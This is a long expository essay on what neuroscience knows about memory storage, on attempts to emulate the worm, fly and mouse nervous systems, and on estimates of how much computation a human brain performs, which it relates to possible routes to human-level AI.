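In 2016 Poo and colleagues, including several leading engram researchers, wrote that there was "a clear consensus" that particular sets of synapses store memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) checked for such a consensus in *What are memories made of?*, a 28-question survey of neuroscientists. They know of no earlier survey on how brains physically store long-term memories.

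The survey ran from late August to mid-October 2024 and went to two groups. The first was mostly people who had published on engrams, and 33 of the 273 who could be reached by email replied (12.1%). The second was people with abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, between 2022 and 2024, and 279 of 3,830 replied (7.3%). The engram experts received $75 for finishing and the others received $20. Of the 312 people who started, 230 finished, including only 25 of the engram experts.

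### Agreement about synapses, disagreement about scale

The central question was whether long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strengths of groups of synapses, rather than of molecular details. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed. The blog post *New Poll Suggests About 29% of Neuroscientists Doubt the Synaptic Memory Theory* (2025) lists the counts: 51 strongly agreed, 111 agreed, 37 were not sure, 26 disagreed and 5 strongly disagreed. About five times as many agreed as disagreed, but most of those who agreed did not agree strongly. Some who agreed added comments such as "wild speculation".

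The "29%" in the blog post's title includes respondents who were not sure. The post's author denies that brains store memories at all, which the survey does not support. But the author is right that the question may have nudged some respondents towards agreeing, because it began by telling them that some neuroscientists think connections and synaptic strengths probably hold most of the information.

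Respondents agreed much less about scale. The survey listed features of the brain from the quantum states of molecules up to structures about 500 nanometres across, and asked which ones a researcher would have to measure to read a memory. Most thought the researcher could ignore the atoms within molecules but would have to measure the 500-nanometre structures. They had no clear agreement about the features in between.

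A majority also thought the researcher would need to know the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. A person can consistently hold this view and the majority view that molecular details are secondary, because the strength of a synapse depends partly on how many receptor molecules it has.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues give one reason to doubt that the positions of dendritic spines fully explain how memories are stored. When researchers chill hippocampal tissue, spines disappear, and they return in the same places when it warms. Yet patients keep their memories after operations in which surgeons cool the brain until its electrical activity stops.

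### The comparison with the genetic code

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare this situation with genetics. A codon is a group of three letters of DNA that usually specifies an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. TGG, for example, specifies tryptophan. Biologists know what each of the 64 codons means, so they can work out which protein a gene encodes even if nobody has studied that gene before.

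Memory researchers have no table like the one that matches codons to amino acids. When a mouse remembers its way through a maze, they can't say whether the memory depends on the number of receptors on particular spines, the overall strength of the connections between groups of neurons, changes that make whole neurons easier to excite, or some combination. They agree that synapses are crucial, but not on which feature, if any, is equivalent to a codon.

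Memory may have no equivalent of the codon, which codes for the same amino acid in almost every living thing. In an artificial neural network, a weight of 0.3 can't be interpreted without knowing the other weights. Researchers still decoded the network that learned modular addition by studying it as a whole, and neuroscientists might likewise have to decode memories one circuit at a time.

These answers support a good part of the premise that neuroscientists cannot yet explain how a brain stores a memory or thinks. Neuroscientists do not know the code, and they disagree about how closely one would have to look to find it. But most of them agree on roughly where memories are, which counts against the stronger claim that they have no idea how memory works. The survey had no questions about how brains think, so it provides no evidence on that half of the premise. It also didn't cover whether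 people who build AI need to know any of this.

### Reading a memory from a preserved brain

The survey also asked people to imagine a complete snapshot of an animal's brain, including its molecules. It asked whether scientists far more advanced than today's could, in principle, read at least one non-trivial memory from the snapshot, such as a password or the route through a maze. Of the respondents, 45.6% thought so and 32.1% did not.

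This is well below the 70.5% who thought memories lie mainly in connections and synaptic strengths. One explanation is that a snapshot might contain a memory that nobody could interpret without more information. When asked what else someone might need to interpret a snapshot, 46.5% chose recordings of changing brain activity, 43.0% chose facts about the animal's experiences and mental states, and 37.0% chose information about what it sensed and how it moved. Only 5.2% chose quantum-level properties.

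Another question was about a real technique, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Technicians use chemicals to lock the brain's proteins in place, then cool the brain until it becomes a glass-like solid. This stops all activity but preserves fine structure. Respondents had to assume the procedure had gone perfectly and estimate the probability that the brain would keep enough information for at least some long-term memories to be decoded in theory. The median estimate was 41%.

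That median is a poor summary because the answers clustered around 75% and around 10%, so many respondents were fairly confident, but in opposite directions. The engram experts had a lower median than the COSYNE group (30% against 50%), but with so few experts the difference could be due to chance. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues shared their view. The correlation between a person's own estimate and their guess about everyone else's was 0.76.

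McKenzie, who co-wrote the survey, argues in *How likely is brain preservation to work* that the doubters mainly think structure alone is not enough. The answers to two further questions, about whether a whole brain emulation could reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour, fit this reading. The median probability that this could work in theory was 40% if the modellers had the animal's preserved brain but recordings of activity only from other members of its species. It was 62% if the recordings came from the same animal.

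McKenzie thinks the doubters are wrong because, for the reason Lichtman gave, memories must lie in stable structures. McKenzie also expects researchers to learn from other brains how structure produces activity. McKenzie may be right, but nobody has yet read a complex memory from a map of synapses. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, a group called Aspirational Neuroscience is offering $100,000 to anyone who does, and experts still argue about which memories would count.

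### How far to trust the answers

More than 90% of those invited did not reply. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong opinions about brain preservation had no special reason to take part. A bigger worry is that COSYNE attracts people who build computational models, and they may find it easier than other neuroscientists to believe that a computer could reproduce a brain.

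The survey also treated long-term memory as one thing. Respondents who think the brain stores skills and personal events differently could explain this only in the comments, which Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues have not yet analysed systematically. The questions about perfect preservation and future science ask for guesses about things nobody has ever observed. A median of 41% on such a question is a rough indication of how open-minded neuroscientists are, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measured success rate.

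All three authors have ties to brain preservation. In a preprint, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclosed that the money came from CryoDAO, a research association on whose board Kendziorra sits. Kendziorra also runs Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that preserves people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later, and McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that terminally ill people should have access to preservation, as the author explained to Mojtahedi (2025), in *I like being alive, and I’d like to stay that way!*

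Preservation looks more promising if memories lie in stable structures, so these ties are a reason for caution about the 70.5% and the 41%, especially given the leading wording. They give much less reason to doubt that neuroscientists disagree about scale, because that result doesn't support the case for preservation. The authors published the questions and all the responses, so anyone can check the analysis.

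No independent group appears to have repeated the survey with neuroscientists, but there have been two related surveys. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) gave people who work in preservation the identical statement about synapses. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed (81%). That is only about ten percentage points more than among the neuroscientists, although the preservation group was tiny and had an obvious stake in the answer.

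For *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) asked 334 American doctors about a patient whose brain was intact down to its synapses and key molecules. The doctors' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that the brain still held enough information about memory and personality for revival to be possible one day. This is lower than the neuroscientists' 41%, but the question was more demanding, and most doctors don't study memory.

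### Why the emulation dates are not dates for AI

Finally, the survey asked when someone would first emulate the whole brain of a roundworm, a mouse and a human. It set a strict standard: nobody could tell the emulation from the original brain by its behaviour. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. The medians were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
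|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human emulation are rough because people had to choose from a list that went up in ten-year steps to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". They are also hard to reconcile with the other answers. The median respondent was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200, but the median probability that an emulation could work even in theory, given a full map and recordings from the same brain, was only 62%. Perhaps some people expected modellers to have other kinds of data. Others may have assumed that emulation is possible when they answered the question about dates.

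Other researchers are more optimistic. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that human brain emulation might happen "in our lifetime". Part of the difficulty is that people have different standards for emulation. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that there is no scientific consensus on what a "good enough" emulation would be.

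The neuroscientists' forecast of 2125 was for copying a brain, not for building human-level AI. Copying a brain requires work that training a network on data does not. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers record the brain's activity while the animal is alive, then destroy the brain to map its structure, and then combine both sets of data in a model. The LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that imaging a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about 10^21 bytes, or a billion terabytes.

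Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, found a similar distinction when they surveyed 67 people from fields including AI, philosophy and forecasting about computers that have experiences. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first computers with experiences to be machine-learning systems rather than brain simulations. The survey was about experience, not intelligence, and the sample probably had too many people who take the idea of such computers seriously.

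The emulation dates do have implications for AI, because an emulated human brain would itself be a digital machine with human-level intelligence, at least if it ran at a useful speed. Human-level AI therefore cannot arrive later than the first such emulation, though it could arrive much earlier by another route. Anyone who accepts the median answers on emulation dates should think there is at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2125 and at least a 90% chance by 2200. Only 10.3% of respondents put the chance of anyone ever emulating a human brain below 10%, even though neuroscientists cannot agree on what a memory is made of.

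## Attempts to simulate whole nervous systems

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, but researchers have tried for decades to emulate the nervous systems of much smaller animals. For two of these, a roundworm and a fruit fly, they have a complete connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. If a connectome were enough to reproduce an animal's behavior, researchers should be able to do so first with these two.

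### The roundworm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed electron-microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells.

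Forty years later there is still no full emulation of the worm. Modellers lack the data to build one, although modern consumer hardware could easily run it, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The map shows, for instance, that one neuron makes six synapses onto another, but not whether they excite or inhibit the receiving neuron, or how strongly. To measure this directly, researchers have to dissect the worm's outer layer, hold the animal still and record from one or a few cells at a time. They have done so for only a small part of the nervous system. As many as 40–50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age, and nobody knows how much that matters.

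Neurons also influence one another without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small chains of amino acids that drift to any cell with the right receptor. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these, and biologists have identified 461 matching pairs of peptide and receptor. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded the responses of others, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different paths from those the wiring predicted, because of signalling outside synapses. As of 2025, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

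The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011. Its simulated worm can crawl, but the simulated neurons drive the body without receiving feedback from it. The modellers also had to take many electrical properties from other species. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, includes this feedback. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles in fluid, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does.

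Zhao and colleagues checked their model neurons against electrical recordings from five real ones. They had no measurements of the synapses, so they had a computer adjust the synapses' properties until the network's activity resembled recordings from live worms. This is a reasonable way to make up for the missing data, but quite different synapses might produce the same activity, and the fitted ones might not behave correctly in a new situation.

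In 2024 Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the worms' biology. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. The researchers estimated that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on emulating the worm, told the McGovern Institute that the history of this work shows "a wiring diagram alone does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain". This seems right, but the worm is weaker evidence that emulation is hopeless, because fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and until recently they could not record from or stimulate large numbers of the worm's neurons. The worm may also be unusually hard to emulate for its size, because most of its neurons send graded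 signals instead of spikes and it relies heavily on signalling outside synapses.

### A very simple model of a neuron

Most simulations of the fruit fly use a model called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It reduces a neuron to a voltage, v, that rises when excitatory input arrives and leaks back to a resting level when the input stops:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The first equation gives the rate at which the voltage changes. V_rest is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV) in the fly model below, and T (20 milliseconds) sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. g is the input from other neurons, which fades at a rate set by τ (5 milliseconds). If the voltage reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires a spike, returns to −52 mV and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Each spike raises g in every downstream neuron by 0.275 mV per synapse if the firing neuron is excitatory,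 or lowers it by the same amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory.

Suppose neuron A makes 200 excitatory synapses onto neuron C, and neuron B makes 100 inhibitory ones. When A fires, C's g jumps by 200 × 0.275 = 55 mV. The equations imply that a single jump in g raises the voltage by at most about 16% of the jump's size, about 9 milliseconds later. C's voltage would therefore rise by 8.7 mV, more than the 7 mV it needs to reach the threshold, so C fires. If A and B fire together, the net jump is 27.5 mV, C's voltage rises by only 4.3 mV, and C doesn't fire. If B fires alone, C's voltage dips and recovers, but nothing downstream changes because C was already silent.

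### The fly brain with one fitted number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used these equations to simulate 127,400 neurons of a fruit fly's brain and about 50 million connections. They took the numbers of synapses from a connectome that a large consortium had made from electron-microscope images. They classed each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory based on the neurotransmitter that a program had predicted from the images.

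Real neurons differ greatly, but every neuron in the model has the same threshold, resting voltage and time constants. The researchers took these values from earlier work and fitted only the 0.275 mV, so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with.

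Although crude, the model correctly identified all ten types of neuron that earlier experiments had found to respond to sugar, and eight of the ten as able to trigger MN9. The details of the wiring mattered. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs when the researchers shuffled those strengths at random.

The most impressive result was a prediction that contradicted earlier work, which had suggested that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e helps attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not enough to stop the response to very strong sugar. Experiments on live flies then confirmed both predictions.

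Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were right. That figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because most of the predictions came from a screen of 106 types of neuron in which the usual answer was "no effect". The researchers activated each type with light in live flies and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of those produced it. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 87%. Outside this screen, the model's accuracy was 84%.

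The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so an inhibitory neuron that acts alone has no effect, like B in the example. The model therefore failed to predict that activating an inhibitory type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron that was holding the movement back. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides.

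The results also depended on which connections were treated as excitatory and which as inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues assumed that the neurotransmitter glutamate inhibits neurons, although in flies it can either inhibit or excite them. When they assumed instead that glutamate is excitatory, the rate of false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

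Researchers have modeled the fly's visual system with similar success. They fixed a network's wiring to match the connectome, then trained its unknown properties on a visual task. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that the model accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to different visual stimuli. Sebastian Seung, a leader of the connectome project, calls such work the beginning of an entirely new field.

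None of this involves learning from experience. The connections in Shiu's model never change, so a simulated fly that was shocked after the same smell a hundred times would still respond to the smell exactly as it did the first time. A real fly learns to avoid the smell. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know how brains store memories.

### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems, which Shiu had joined, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats banana while a simulated brain flickers beside it. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, then wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

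The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
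4. Controllers in an existing virtual body carry out these instructions, which changes what the fly senses.

The brain model therefore doesn't move the legs. The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but Eon used only a few and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. The video also included simulated vision, which Eon describes as somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on the simulated fly's behavior.

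The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the best objection to calling this an upload. Someone could replace the brain model with a script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk forward, and the video would look much the same. The brain model may well be doing something realistic, but the video is no evidence of it. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. But by that definition, Shiu's original model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so were many ordinary neuroscience models.

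One gap was the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements. In June 2026, Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'* reported that researchers had mapped one fly's brain and cord together and found that local circuits near the body parts involved control many behaviours. In September, another team published a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Modellers can now in principle follow a signal from the fly's senses through the brain to the motor neurons.

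Within two weeks, people had posted videos of this fly's brain running Doom, trading cryptocurrency and playing the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the available code behind such demonstrations and found that most did not show a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber player had learned a single song, made little use of its visual input and failed on other songs. In other projects, the performance came mainly from a flexible trained program on top of the connectome.

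Mineault's explanation of why nobody has uploaded a fly is much the same as the explanation for the worm. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell. Mineault also points out that flies are a favourable case, because their brains are very alike and their wiring determines much of what they do. Learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex, so a method that works on a fly's feeding circuit may reveal little about the cortex.

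*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading lifelike behaviour can be. The researchers connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They wired the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs and the combination makes no biological sense. All the learning took place in the artificial network. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, but they do not report trying it.

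### Mice and people

The fly has the largest brain for which anyone has a complete connectome. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes how far researchers have got with five animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All, in several worms | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
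| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 mm³ of cortex | Small local samples |

Even the better recordings have serious limits. Most of the large ones track calcium inside neurons, which changes too slowly to show individual spikes, and they last only minutes or hours. Mapping is less constrained by time because researchers can slice and image dead tissue slowly. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* therefore predicts that connectomes of larger brains will become feasible well before anyone can record all the neurons in them. Modellers would then have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

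The mapped cube of mouse cortex is about a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The human cube is less than a millionth of a human brain, and when the report on it came out, people had fully checked the computer's tracing for only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for the zebrafish, but at $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion.

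A simulation can be much larger than any wiring map if its makers use rules to generate the missing connections. In November 2025 a team that included the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. It had about 9 million neurons, each made up of many electrical compartments, and 26 billion synapses. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. Nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole mouse cortex, so the team had to generate the connections from data about cell types and the pathways between regions. The model did not learn. It showed that a computer can run a network of that size and detail, but not that the network works like a mouse's.

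The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 and said in 2009 that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 the project published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons. The model reproduced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in real tissue, but it didn't perform any of the tasks for which a rat uses its cortex.

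The Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023 at a cost of about €600 million, also set out to simulate a human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow focus and its management. The project later shifted towards brain atlases, databases and computing tools, and it ended without a simulated human brain.

This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. But researchers estimate that it will take another 10 to 15 years just to map one, according to the McGovern Institute. The Allen Institute estimates three to eight years for full emulations of the fly and zebrafish brains, which is at least compatible with the data researchers already have or expect soon.

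### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Even perfect data might leave people unable to say how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It has 3,510 transistors and ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out every connection. Because engineers know exactly what a transistor does, this map was enough to simulate the chip perfectly and run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on it.

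Jonas and Kording treated the three games as behaviours and applied standard neuroscience methods. To imitate studies of brain damage, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 no game would start. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and one game may need an operation that another doesn't. A careless researcher might therefore mistake a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs for one dedicated to that game.

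Other methods did no better. A program that sorted transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording also analysed the activity of single transistors, correlations between transistors, and recordings of the whole chip. They found many patterns, but these did not reveal the cycle that computer science students learn, in which the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

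Neuroscientists disagreed about this work. When Jonas presented it at a workshop, some of the audience loved it, while others said the analogy went too far and attacked a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The critics have a point, because good experimenters start with a hypothesis and choose a task that isolates one ability, whereas a video game uses most of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. A game's rules are also in the program that the chip reads from memory, so nobody could have found them by studying the transistors alone. As far as anyone knows, brains have no such clean division between hardware and program.

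The chip, however, should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it is small, has no randomness, and lets researchers observe and change every part. Jonas and Kording's result is good evidence that collecting more data and running standard analyses will not be enough to explain a brain. It is weaker evidence that understanding is out of reach, because researchers have sometimes figured out how a system works by studying its parts, as they did for the small network that learned modular addition.

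A team could have copied the chip without knowing anything about instructions or registers, if they knew its wiring and how a transistor behaves. Copying a brain this way is much harder, because neurons are far more varied and complicated than transistors, and researchers have measured only a few neurons well.

### Which routes to AI this affects

This evidence bears most directly on emulation. A wiring diagram was not enough to simulate the worm, but in the fly, some simple reflexes could be predicted from the wiring, whether each connection excites or inhibits, and a crude model of the neuron. Emulating a working human brain, which would also have to learn, is far harder, so it is understandable that the neuroscientists in the 2024 survey put human emulation a century away.

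Models like Shiu's can help researchers form hypotheses about what a circuit does and choose experiments to test them, which speeds up the search for the brain's principles. But these models have fixed connections, so they cannot show how brains learn, which is the principle AI researchers would most like to borrow.

These attempts have almost no bearing on systems that engineers train on data, because those systems don't need a connectome. If anything, the digital sphinx is a small example of training succeeding without biology. It is worthless as a model of an animal, but it would have satisfied an engineer who only wanted a virtual body to walk.

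## Estimates of how much computing a brain does

Missing data about neurons has held back simulations of nervous systems. It also makes it hard to say how powerful a computer must be to do what a brain does, although researchers can express their uncertainty as a range of numbers. They usually measure computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (such as adding or multiplying two numbers) that a computer performs each second.

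The most thorough attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith trained in philosophy, not neuroscience, did not seek a representative sample of experts, and asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative.

### The basic sum

Carlsmith starts from the signals that neurons send one another. A model that gets these signals right can leave out most of what happens inside each cell. The sum is

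FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × operations per spike

Most estimates of the number of synapses fall between 10^14 and 10^15. The average spike rate is low because spikes use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He put the average in the cortex at about 0.16 spikes per second, and Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1. Some older estimates used an average of 100, a rate that some neurons can exceed.

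The number of operations per spike depends on how neurons work. On the simplest view, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and computing this change takes one addition. A more detailed model also tracks how the effect fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for that, and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in total.

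Low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

High: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The high estimate is 10,000 times the low one. Uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for a factor of 10, and uncertainty about the spike rate accounts for another 10. Better measurements could settle both without any theory of how the brain thinks. Only the remaining factor of 100 comes from not knowing what a synapse does with a spike.

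A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. A simple spiking model needs about 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks ions flowing through the cell's membrane, needs about 1,200 operations, or roughly 10^17 FLOP/s. Both totals fall within the range.

The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what rule the brain uses. A rule like Hebb's takes perhaps three to five operations per change, and methods like backpropagation roughly double the work of running the network. An allowance of 100 operations per spike covers either, but a more elaborate rule could exceed it. Carlsmith argues that failing to rule out a large number is not a reason to expect one. That seems fair, but it also means the true figure could be above the top of the range.

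Some of the brain's other signals may be important yet take little computing to simulate. Leaving out neuropeptides makes simulations of the roundworm worse, but neuropeptides spread slowly, and a nerve ending may fire about 400 times before it releases one packet of them. The brain also has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons. Some of these cells affect signalling, but each uses only around 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that they do less of the brain's computing.

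### Three other methods

Carlsmith calls this sum the mechanistic method and compares it with three others:

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, from the retina | Programs that do or predict what the retina does | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | A program that labels photographs | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
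| Limit | The brain's energy supply | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | How fast signals move between neurons | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. It has about a million output fibres. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, and he assumed ten detections per second for each fibre:

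1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as large as the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses neurons, synapses, weight or energy. Scaling up Moravec's estimate for the retina by that range gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the brain. Recent neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells need far more computation, and scaling them up gives 10^16 to 10^20. Part of the gap is probably because Moravec estimated the computation needed to detect edges and movement, while the networks reproduce the retina's signals.

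For the visual cortex, Carlsmith uses a network that labels photographs about as accurately as people do on a standard test. The network needs 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten pictures per second. It is hard to decide what share of the visual cortex does this job, and Carlsmith compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The resulting range agrees well with the mechanistic one, but the agreement is weak support because the range depends on guesses.

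The limit method relies on a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer discovered. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At the brain's temperature of 310 K, this is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each useful step erases at least one bit, and one arithmetic operation can stand in for each step, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's computing. Neither assumption is certain. In theory, a machine can compute while erasing almost nothing, but the brain does not look like such a machine, since a single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

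The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move signals around. Carlsmith takes its figures from AI Impacts without having checked them.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

### How complicated one neuron can be

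The best evidence for a much higher figure concerns dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. The simplest models of a neuron add up all its inputs and apply one rule to the total. Real dendrites can do more, because inputs that arrive close together on one branch can strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. They used a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron rather than a living cell. They fed the model random patterns of input at more than a thousand synapses and trained networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers of 128 units accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the simulated neuron's voltage. The published version of the paper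 (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers. ELSC, the researchers' own institute, puts this at about 600 to 900 artificial units per biological neuron (*In the Spotlight*).

Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them, a network with one hidden layer (a single layer between input and output) was enough. The best-studied form of LTP also depends on these receptors, so they seem to matter both for how a neuron learns and for how it responds from moment to moment. For the simple integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind in the fly simulations, the researchers needed only a single unit.

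Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network would need. The first layer multiplies 1,278 inputs at 35 moments in time by the weights of 128 units, which takes 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers take 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, and the network runs a thousand times per second, so one neuron needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. A hundred billion such neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's main range.

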